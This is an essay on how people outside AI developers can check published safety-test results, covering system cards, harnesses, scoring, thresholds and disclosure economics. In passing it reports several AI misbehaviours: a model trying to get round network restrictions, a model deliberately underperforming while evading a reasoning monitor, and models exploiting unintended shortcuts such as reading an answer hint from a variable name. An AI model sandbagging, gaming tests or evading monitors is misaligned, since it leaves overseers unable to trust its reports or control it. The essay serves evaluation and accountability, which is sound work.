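# How outsiders can check AI developers' published test results

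## From a test run to a published claim

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then publish some of the results. The results help them decide whether to release a model, who may use it and which requests it should refuse. Most people affected by those decisions work outside the company and can check its claims using only what it has released. That may be a conclusion with no supporting detail, a description of how it ran the tests, records of the individual attempts, or the model itself.

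A dangerous capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful when someone tries hard to make it, such as break into a computer or troubleshoot a failed virology experiment. A test of behaviour measures what the model tends to do during a task, such as whether it lies or works around a restriction. A refusal may be the good result in a test of behaviour, but it gets in the way of a capability test, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of online influence campaigns on a "helpful-only" version, one without the usual training to refuse. That version stayed well below the skill needed to run a campaign on its own, and the finished model refused the tasks. The card also assesses behaviour, and reports occasional cases in which Anthropic's monitoring caught the model trying to get round network restrictions.

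A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, is the report a developer publishes with a model. It contains the developer's test results and the safety conclusions the developer draws from them. It may include little detail about how the developer got those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Two kinds of people outside the company examine this evidence, and news coverage tends to call both "independent". From here on, "outsider" means anyone whom the developer does not employ and who sees only what it has published or opened to the public. An appointed evaluator is an outside body that the developer or a government lets see unpublished evidence or models. Irregular, a security lab, was an appointed evaluator when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability. It published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*,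 which gives average success rates by category. Irregular had access to the model and the challenges, but readers of its account have neither, so for them the account is another published claim based on a test run they can't inspect.

### The chain, link by link

The example used throughout is invented. A developer gives its new model 40 hacking tasks and lets it try each one five times. Of the 200 attempts, 70 (35%) succeed. The developer's stated danger threshold is an average success rate of 50%, and it publishes the single sentence "the model is below the threshold".

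Getting from a test run to the published claim involves ten things: the model version, the safeguards, the harness and elicitation, the tasks, the attempts, the scoring, the per-task scores, the average, the threshold and the conclusion. A mistake or an undisclosed choice in any of them can make the claim misleading.

Checking a result begins with identifying the model that was tested. Developers save many versions during training, and the one they test may differ from the one they release. Knowing the model's name isn't always enough either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the two names for a single model with different levels of safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. A claim about what "the model" can do in biology could therefore be true with one level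 of safeguards and false with the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the safeguards can affect a test result. One of its tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both scores and relied on the higher one. If it had published only the lower score, the figure would have been accurate but misleading.

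Counting refusals as successes is a deliberately cautious rule. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, instead left refused questions out of the calculation. The choice of rule could decide the outcome of the invented case. If 30 of the 130 failed attempts were refusals, OpenAI's rule would raise the result to 100 out of 200, or 50%. Under SecureBio's rule, it would take 60 refusals to reach 50% (70 out of 140).

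The developer then runs the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Elicitation is the wider effort to get the model's best performance, through prompts, extra attempts, more computing power or further training. A score can be too low because a tool accidentally broke or because the developer chose to stop trying early. OpenAI calls its capability results a "lower bound" because better prompting, longer runs or a different harness might reveal more capability.

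A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it held back in its real tests. But a low score is now weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be, and OpenAI concedes that it would probably fail to catch covert underperformance reliably.

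Faulty tasks can make a score too high or too low. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in through a different historical flaw that it recalled. In a protein-binding test, some interim versions of the model inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". Such faults raise scores, which is less worrying in a danger test than lowering them. Impossible tasks lower scores, and OpenAI has dropped an older test of research skill partly because some of its problems turned out to be impossible under test conditions. If 12 of the 40 invented tasks had been impossible, the model would have succeeded in half of its attempts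 at the solvable ones, but the published sentence would be the same.

The developer then has to mark the attempts and combine the marks into one number. ExploitBench credits the model with everything it achieved on a flaw across five attempts. Averaging over attempts is much harsher. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Which figure matters depends on the threat. An attacker who needs only some computing time to retry needs only one success. In the invented test, the 70 successes could all come from 14 tasks that the model solves every time, or they could be spread so that it solves each of the 40 tasks at least once. The average would be 35% in every case, but the share of tasks solved at least once could be anywhere from 35% to 100%.

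Grading can also go wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader of another hacking test could not reliably detect whether the model had exploited the intended flaw, so it added a second check. Anthropic lowered a published score for Claude Opus 4.6 on a web-search test from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved detector found three more problems that the model had solved in an unintended way. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after the Astra card came out, OpenAI revised its figures on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original run. Developers deserve some credit for making these small corrections publicly, but in each case the developer found the fault in its own material.

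Even a correct average can have a vague label. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, to one subset, one split within that subset and one scoring rule. The same label would also fit many scores from other subsets, splits or scoring rules.

Turning a test score into a verdict requires a threshold, which somebody has to choose. For one of its protein tests, OpenAI provisionally chose 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said the choice was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, so a moderately different threshold would have led to the same verdict. With other scores, such a change could reverse the verdict, and a developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the score can choose the verdict too. Readers can't tell from the statement "the model is below the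 threshold" when the developer set the threshold.

The largest inference is the last one, from a test result to a claim about danger. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure: testers list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and act if it can. A reassuring result rests on three assumptions: that the list covers the relevant threats, that a model which fails a proxy task would also fail at the real thing because no route to harm bypasses the skill under test, and that the testers have drawn out what the model can do. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies the same gap in DeepMind's written argument that its model could not scheme against its overseers: the tests measured behaviour on particular tasks, but the claim was that the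 model lacked dangerous capabilities.

A developer also chooses which results to include in its argument. It might report only tests run with the safeguards on. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), lists this practice among the known problems. When several tests disagree, someone has to weigh them. On biological and chemical weapons, Astra passed three of the four thresholds for OpenAI's "High" level, two of them on tests that may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI decided without a formula to treat the model as High as a precaution.

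### Four levels of disclosure

What a developer publishes determines which of these links an outsider can inspect. The table sorts disclosure into four levels.

| Level | What the developer makes public | Links an outsider can inspect | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The verdict, sometimes with the average and the threshold | The conclusion, and any number stated beside it | "The model is below the threshold" |
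| Method | How it built and ran the test | Model version, safeguards, harness and elicitation, tasks, number of attempts, scoring rule, reasons for the threshold | 40 tasks, five attempts each, the tools and time allowed, what counts as success |
| Raw results | Per-task scores, and transcripts (the full record of what the model was given, wrote and did in one attempt) | Per-task scores and the average, plus any faults in harness, tasks or scoring that show in the transcripts | 200 marked attempts, 70 of them successes |
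| Model access | The model, for outsiders to run | What the available version does now, with whatever safeguards it carries; nothing of the original run | A chance to set the model hacking tasks |

A developer can publish a conclusion well before the system card. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which its own rules require the strictest protections. It published the system card on September 3.

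Meeting one level doesn't mean meeting the ones below it. A developer can sell public access to a model without disclosing how it got the scores it advertises, and this is common. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. Where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same thing, the developers had supplied these settings in 0.0% of cases and the third parties in 16.6%. The figures cover benchmarks of every kind, not specifically danger tests, but they show that public access to a model is little indication that the method used to test it is public too.

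A developer can also describe its method at length and still leave outsiders unable to replicate the results, because the test relied on an unreleased version of the model, a private harness, or secret questions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly detailed report may not make replication possible for this reason. For example, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra in several biology tests. Outsiders can read what OpenAI did with it, but they can only try the version that refuses some requests.

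### Three questions about a published number

An outsider who doubts the 35% might be doubting any of three things.

One question is whether the developer computed the number correctly from what happened. Answering it requires re-analysis, which means recomputing or reinterpreting the result from the developer's raw results, without running the model. A reader who has the marks for all 200 attempts can count the successes, and one who has the transcripts can check whether each success deserved its mark.

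Outsiders can also check whether a result is stable by replicating it, which means running the test again on the model and comparing the scores. Other sciences also distinguish replicating a result from reproducing it. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a study of how well AI systems can check social science papers, follows the American National Academies in using "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and methods, and "replicability" for results that hold up with new data and the same methods. Replication requires access to the model and enough detail about the method to repeat the test, and a mismatch can be easy to misinterpret. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), researchers reran three models on fourteen public tests and compared the scores with the official records item by item. They couldn't make this comparison on one test because the row order in the data-processing software had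 changed, so the same procedure selected different examples. An outsider who looked only at the two averages might have blamed the model or the original testers.

A correct and repeatable number may still not support the conclusion drawn from it. This is a question of validity, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides it into kinds that also apply to the invented test. Construct validity is whether the 40 tasks measure hacking skill or something else, such as familiarity with a style of puzzle. Content validity is whether they cover the kinds of hacking that make up the danger. External validity is whether the success rate would hold against real networks with real defenders. Strength in one kind does not make up for weakness in another. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*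 (2026), for example, evidence that a test measures the right thing does not justify generalising to other settings. The usual shortcut in testing is to compare a new measure with an established one, but the assessment of loss-of-control evidence had to omit that check because no accepted standard exists for the abilities in question.

The answers are independent of one another. Suppose an outsider recounts the invented attempts and finds 72 successes instead of 70. The developer made an error, but the average is now 36% and the conclusion still holds. Now suppose the count is right and a rerun gives 35% again, but the harness cut every attempt off after ten minutes, when a real intruder would have days. Neither re-analysis nor replication would reveal a problem, but a reader would still learn very little from "the model is below the threshold" about what the model could do for that intruder.

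## Conclusions published alone, and how much they can tell a reader

In the invented test, readers get only the sentence "the model is below the threshold" and nothing to check it against. The sentence can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often developers would publish it about a harmless model than about a dangerous one. Readers can calculate that strength with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

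### What the sentence does to the odds

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it could do the harm the threshold stands for. Let m be the chance that the test misses a real danger, f the chance that it raises a false alarm about a harmless model, and d the chance that the developer says "below the threshold" despite a positive result. The developer could do this by lying, by moving the threshold after seeing the score, or by rerunning the test until the score drops.

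A dangerous model can get the sentence because the test misses it, or because the test catches it and the developer says "below" anyway. A harmless model gets it if the test clears it, or if the test raises a false alarm that the developer doesn't report. So:

P(says safe | dangerous) = m + (1 − m)d

P(says safe | not dangerous) = (1 − f) + fd

Suppose that m = 0.3, f = 0.1 and d = 0.2, which are invented values like the rest of the example. Of 1,000 models in the same position, 200 are dangerous. The test misses 60 of these and catches 140, but developers report 28 of the 140 as safe, so 88 dangerous models are reported as safe. Of the 800 harmless models, the test clears 720 and raises false alarms on 80. Developers report 16 of those 80 as safe, so 736 harmless models are reported as safe. A reader who sees the sentence is therefore looking at one of 824 models, 88 of which are dangerous,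 and the chance of danger has fallen from 20% to 10.7%.

The table repeats the calculation for other values, always with f = 0.1.

| Chance of a miss (m) | Chance of concealment (d) | Dangerous models called safe | Harmless models called safe | Chance of danger after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 44% | 92% | 10.7% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% | 90% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 24% | 92% | 6.1% |
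| 0.05 | 0 | 5% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 20% |

If the developer would say "below" whatever happened, the reader learns nothing from the report. The reader also learns nothing in the bottom row, even though the developer is perfectly honest. The test in that row clears nine in ten dangerous models, exactly as often as it clears harmless ones, so its result can't help the reader tell them apart. A harness that stops every attempt after ten minutes could easily make a test miss this much.

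Honesty also matters more as the test gets better. With m = 0.3, removing all concealment lowers the reader's probability that the model is dangerous only from 10.7% to 7.7%. With m = 0.05, it lowers that probability from 6.1% to 1.4%, because most dangerous models that get the sentence get it through concealment.

A reader who sees only the verdict knows neither m nor d and has to average over their possible values. Suppose the reader thinks m is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, and gives a 20% chance that this developer conceals every positive result and an 80% chance that it conceals none. The averages are m = 0.3 and d = 0.2. If the quality of the test is unrelated to the developer's honesty, the reader can put those averages into the formulas and gets 10.7% again. Treating the developer as certainly honest because it is probably honest gives 7.7%, which is too low.

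Test quality and honesty may well be connected, though. A developer that would never misreport a result can still publish the conclusion it wants by running a test that rarely finds anything. The conclusion could read the same if the test were thorough, so readers need at least a description of the method to tell the difference.

### When talk costs nothing

So far the value of d has been arbitrary. Economists have a theory of where it comes from, based on what they call cheap talk, in which a speaker knows more than the listener, cares how the listener responds, and can say anything without direct penalty.

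*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant. A firm wants to put able people in a demanding job and less able people in an easier one, but only the applicant knows her ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, the firm can ask her, since she has no reason to lie. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she'll claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from asking. More generally, cheap talk conveys nothing when every type of speaker wants the same response (*Signaling Games*, a 2007 survey). A developer that wants its model on sale with as few restrictions as possible, whatever the model can do, is in the same position as the applicant who wants the better-paid job. Readers should then set d at 1, even if they think well of the developer's character.

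Real developers are probably not quite in that position, because they would also suffer if one of their models helped someone shut down a hospital network. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the two sides' interests partly overlap. In its model, the speaker reports only which of several ranges his information falls in, never exactly what he knows. Under some further assumptions, the ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, so the result stands.

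Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants precautions equal to the danger, the developer always wants them 0.1 lower, and each side prefers outcomes closer to its ideal. The developer can say "low" or "high", and the only stable dividing line between the two is 0.7. If the public hears "low", it assumes the average of the values from 0 to 0.7 and takes precautions of 0.35. If it hears "high", it takes precautions of 0.85. A developer whose model is at 0.7 wants precautions of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the two words. Developers with safer models prefer "low", and those with more dangerous models prefer "high".

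"Low" therefore covers 70% of the scale. The public knows how developers use the word, so it isn't misled, but it can't tell a model at 0.05 from one at 0.65. Adding more labels wouldn't help, because with this much disagreement no division into three ranges is stable. As the gap between the two sides widens, the dividing line moves up, and once the gap reaches 0.25, every developer says "low" and the word conveys no information.

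The theory also allows the listener to ignore everything the speaker says, and the speaker, knowing this, to talk nonsense, even when both want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd for people who share a language. Listeners normally start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes laboratory versions of these games in which people were more honest than the theory predicts. Senders' messages carried more information than predicted, and receivers relied on them more. That is some reason to set d below 1 even for a developer with a strong motive to reassure. I would be wary of relying on it, though, because the experiments studied individuals, whereas many people handle a developer's verdict before it is published.

 

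### When readers could check the facts

Cheap talk models assume that nobody can verify what the speaker says. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studies the opposite case, in which a seller may stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify any statement. Its example is a seller with sealed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst when a seller is silent, every seller with something to show does better by showing it, and buyers end up learning what every box holds.

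In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

This reasoning would apply to the invented test if anyone could verify a published score. A developer whose model scored 10% would publish that score so that readers wouldn't mistake it for 49%. A developer at 20% would then do the same, and so on up the scale. Readers could infer that anyone who still published only "below the threshold" had a score just under 50%.

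That inference fails for a real bare verdict because readers can't verify the score. A developer could report 10% even if the model scored 35%. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "Below the threshold", with no threshold, test or score attached, is much closer to the doctor's claim.

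Even a checkable score might not be enough. Milgrom points out that his result assumes the buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer might run six hacking tests and publish only the three lowest scores, all of them accurate. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable items. The buyer should then assume that each unreported item is no better than the worst reported one. Readers of a system card that reports only a few tests could make the same assumption about the others, if they knew that other tests existed.

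Developers can also have innocent reasons for withholding results. Publishing details might help attackers, and once readers accept that as a possible reason, they can no longer infer that a missing score is a bad one. Readers tend to be too generous anyway. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game and found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders, on average, predicted this accurately. Readers of safety verdicts get very little such feedback, because most verdicts are never followed by an event that would show whether they were right.

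### Admissions against the developer's interest

An alarming verdict, by contrast, is equally informative in the Bayesian model whether the developer conceals no positive results or nine in ten. A developer says "above the threshold" only when the test comes out positive and the developer chooses to report it. The chance of that is (1 − m)(1 − d) for a dangerous model and f(1 − d) for a harmless one, so the factor (1 − d) cancels out when the reader compares the two. With m = 0.3 and f = 0.1, a dangerous model is seven times as likely as a harmless one to get the alarming verdict, which raises the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to 64%.

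On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for hacking. The protections that go with that level cost money and limit who can use the model. A company seems unlikely to accept them for a model it believes is harmless, so readers can give OpenAI's conclusion a good deal of weight even without seeing the test transcripts.

Readers shouldn't take an alarming verdict entirely at face value, because a company can have other reasons to publish one. By saying "Critical", it also tells customers that the model is exceptionally good at a valuable skill. Developers sometimes choose the higher level as a precaution, as OpenAI did with Astra on biological and chemical weapons. If the invented developer had a 10% chance of saying "above" after a negative result, and still concealed one positive result in five, the alarming verdict would raise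 the reader's estimate to 46% instead of 64%. OpenAI's statement in August that it could not rule out "Critical" was also weaker evidence, because a company can say that after an inconclusive test.

An admission is also evidence about the developer's candour. The reader above gave a 20% chance that the developer conceals every positive result, and a single admission rules that out. The developer's next reassuring verdict, from a test of the same quality, would then lower a 20% risk to 7.7% instead of 10.7%. This assumes that a developer who is candid about one danger will be candid about others, which may not be true. OpenAI would have had trouble playing down Astra's hacking ability because Irregular had tested it too. A developer can more easily play down a danger that nobody else has tested for.

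### Reputation, liability and the risk of being caught

Reassuring verdicts need some other support, most obviously the possibility that a false one will hurt the developer later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats talk with no penalty for lying and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, with talk where lying carries some penalty in between. Most published verdicts probably fall in the middle.

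A developer that publishes a false safety verdict can lose business. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high to protect the profit they earn on future sales. This motive would deter false safety verdicts only if customers discovered them and cared. A customer who buys a model to write software may not care much that it is better at hacking than the developer admitted. *Signaling Games* notes that a concern for reputation can make messages either more or less informative, depending on the setting.

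Liability can work even when nobody can verify the claim. In Grossman's example, a buyer can't easily judge how well a car was built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the manufacturer can promise to pay if it does. A buyer with a full warranty needn't worry about quality, and should suspect any seller who offers less. A developer could similarly accept responsibility for the damage that attackers do with its model.

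But the analogy is strained. Grossman assumes that both sides can observe the breakdown and that only the seller's quality affects how likely it is. After a break-in, investigators may never learn which model the intruder used, and the outcome also depends on the intruder's skill and the victim's defences. The victim may never have bought anything from the developer, and the losses could exceed everything the developer owns.

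Lost business, compensation and legal penalties for false statements all enter the same sum. A false claim doesn't pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the claim

Suppose releasing the invented model without extra restrictions is worth $100 million to the developer. If a false verdict has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. At a 50% chance, the penalty only has to exceed $200 million. Raising the chance of detection can therefore substitute for very large penalties, which courts may be unwilling to impose and companies may be unable to pay.

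For the condition to hold, detection has to come soon enough to matter to the people making the decision. If a few weeks' lead over a competitor is very valuable, they may accept a penalty that arrives three years later, possibly after they have left. The gain from a false claim also grows with the stakes of the release, so a penalty that deters false claims about a minor model may not deter them about a major one.

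A vague claim also protects the developer because it is hard to disprove. To prove the invented developer's claim false, someone would have to show that the score was at least 50%, but readers can't tell from the published sentence which test produced the score. Unless an employee speaks out, a false conclusion published alone may have almost no chance of being detected. A developer that names the test, the threshold and the score makes its claim easier to disprove, which gives the claim more weight even before anyone has tried to disprove it.

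Finally, the threat of punishment deters only claims the developer knows to be false. In the model, it can reduce d to 0 and lower the reader's figure from 10.7% to 7.7%, but it does not lower m. It might even raise m, because if the law punishes deliberate falsehood and ignores poor testing, a developer's safest course is to run a weak test and sincerely report the result. Liability for the harm itself, whatever the developer believed, would at least give the developer a reason to find out whether its claim is true.

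### How a few checkers can protect everyone else

Very few readers could check a hacking test, even with all the records. They don't need to, as long as somebody competent does and publishes the result. The developer makes the same claim to everyone, so it can't mislead only the readers who will never check. If one specialist exposes a false claim, the developer faces the penalty in front of its whole audience.

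The chance of detecting a falsehood rises quickly with the number of checkers. If each checker works independently and has a 20% chance of finding a given falsehood, the chance that at least one finds it is 67% with five checkers and 89% with ten. With the $100 million gain from the earlier example, the penalty needed to deter the false claim falls from $500 million with one checker to about $112 million with ten.

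It is generous to assume that specialists' checks are independent, because ten specialists who rely on the same incomplete records may all miss the same thing. Their ten checks are then worth little more than one. There may also be too few checkers, because the work takes time and money and mostly benefits people who don't pay for it.

Ordinary readers also have to decide whether to believe the checker, so the problem of cheap talk applies to the checker too. A second informed speaker helps. *Signaling Games* describes when two people who both know the truth will both report it honestly. Their biases have to be small enough that the listener can respond to any disagreement in a way that neither of them likes. For a safety test, that response might be to delay the release until the two sides settle the disagreement, but this wouldn't deter a checker who wants a delay from misreporting.

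If a developer publishes only the conclusion that "the model is below the threshold", each outside checker has almost no chance of finding a falsehood, and ten checkers will do hardly better than one. Their chances improve once the developer describes the tasks, the time limits and the scoring rule, because a specialist can then judge whether a dangerous model would also have failed the test.

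## Published methods, and whether the test could have found the danger

A description of the method contains no results to recount, but it can help a reader estimate m, the chance of a miss. In the invented case, the reader who couldn't tell whether m was 0.05 or 0.55 put the chance of danger at 10.7%. Her figure drops to 6.1% if the description persuades her that m is 0.05, and rises to 14.8%, not far below the 20% she started with, if it persuades her that m is 0.55. Readers can't get a number as exact as 0.55 from a description, but people who have run such tests can often tell whether a dangerous model would have failed this one too.

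### Ruling a danger out, and ruling it in

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), Righetti (2024) judges whether a test can rule out a danger by asking whether it is clearly easier than the harmful task it stands for, and whether the model clearly fails it. If both are true, the test rules out the danger, because a model that can't do the easier task won't manage the harder one. If the test is harder than the real task, a model can fail it and still be dangerous. A model that passes an easy test may or may not be dangerous.

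Other tests can rule a danger in. They have to be so demanding and realistic that a model could hardly succeed without the dangerous ability. Few tests can both rule a danger in and rule it out, so a reader needs to know which of these the developer thinks its test can do, and at what score.

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state what different scores would show about a model's danger. Its example is a made-up multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skill, since picking an answer from a list is easier than helping someone in a lab. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of danger and calls for more testing. STREAM also asks developers to state whether they chose the 60% threshold before or after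 seeing the model's score.

The invented hacking test has a threshold of 50%, but the developer hasn't said what that score means. If the 40 tasks are textbook exercises, a model that succeeds in 35% of its attempts isn't clearly failing. If they are puzzles for elite professionals, a model could fail nearly all of them and still break into a clinic that never updates its software.

### What missing details hide

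STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance, test construction and scoring, elicitation, performance, baselines, and interpretation. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write the standard, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

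**Threat relevance.** A developer should say who might misuse the model, for what, and which skill they lack that the model would supply. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the test is relevant to the danger. An example question helps a great deal. The Claude Opus 4 report includes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether these ask for facts anyone could look up or a plan somebody could follow. The developer can black out the pathogen's name and still show how hard a question is.

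**Construction and scoring.** This group covers the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and who or what marks the answers. Without these details, readers can't tell how hard the test is, and the o3 report shows how much that can matter. OpenAI ran a test of virology troubleshooting in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio used that format on both models, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. OpenAI had stated the format it used, but a reader who didn't know about the harder one would have had no reason to suspect a problem. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out,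 so OpenAI was hardly concealing anything.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Righetti notes that only 43% of the virology questions in one popular knowledge test were free of errors. A model with a mediocre score on a test that faulty may already be as good as the experts.

Developers sometimes publish the details but scatter them. Partly for this reason, McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for what is in the model report itself. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a short template for three models from what their developers had made public. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not determine the scoring metric or the prompting method behind the benchmark scores. OLMo 2 is an open model with unusually full documentation, but they still often had to look up the benchmarks' own papers to learn which metric its developers had used. OLMo 2's safety result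 was a single average over six sets of questions, so readers couldn't tell whether the model did badly on, say, toxicity and well on everything else.

Under elicitation, STREAM includes the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the effort testers made to get the model's best performance. A developer that tested only an earlier version should estimate how much that version's abilities differ from those of the released one.

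The developer should also say which safeguards were active, whether testers tried to get round them, and how many questions the model refused. Testing a version without refusal training can keep refusals from lowering the score, but it isn't always enough. In two of the chemical and biological tests on o1, the version with safeguards scored better than the one without. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model to stop refusing may also make it less capable, so they want developers to test both versions.

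**Performance.** Developers should report the average score, the spread of scores and the number of runs. Without these, readers can't tell how easily chance could have produced a different result. If the 200 invented attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 35% would run from about 28% to 42%, safely below the threshold. But five attempts at the same task are not independent. If the model solves 14 tasks every time and never solves the other 26, the average is still 35%, but the test amounts to only 40 trials, and the interval runs from about 20% to just under 50%.

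Results under other conditions also matter because they show whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' made-up examples, a model averages 47.3% in the standard set-up and 63.7% with more supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five tries.

**Baselines.** A score is hard to interpret without a comparison, and human experts usually provide the best one. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts took a harder version than the model did, which biases that comparison in the model's favor.

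Human baselines need a method section of their own. Experts who are rushed, badly paid or working outside their field will score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

**Interpretation.** A developer should state what results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues call these "falsification" conditions, and they matter most when a developer has to weigh many tests together. In their example, a developer tells two government institutes in advance that it will move the model up a risk level if at least three of five conditions are met, including the model beating the average expert on two or more tests and a majority of an expert panel calling for stronger protections. The developer can change its mind later, but it has to say so openly.

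Without such conditions, a reader can't tell whether any result would have counted as bad news. This makes it harder to rule out a d close to 1 in the Bayesian calculation. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than bind itself to a formula, and they ask only for an indicative set of results that would have caused alarm.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

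The set-up alone can change a score substantially. The best recent example is ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning rather than danger. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 the foundation that runs the test published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

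| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts. This difference explains almost none of the gap, since the scores at maximum effort are 62.7% and 98.6%. A reader who saw only one column of the table could also be misled about reasoning effort, which appears to matter enormously in the middle column and hardly at all in the right-hand column.

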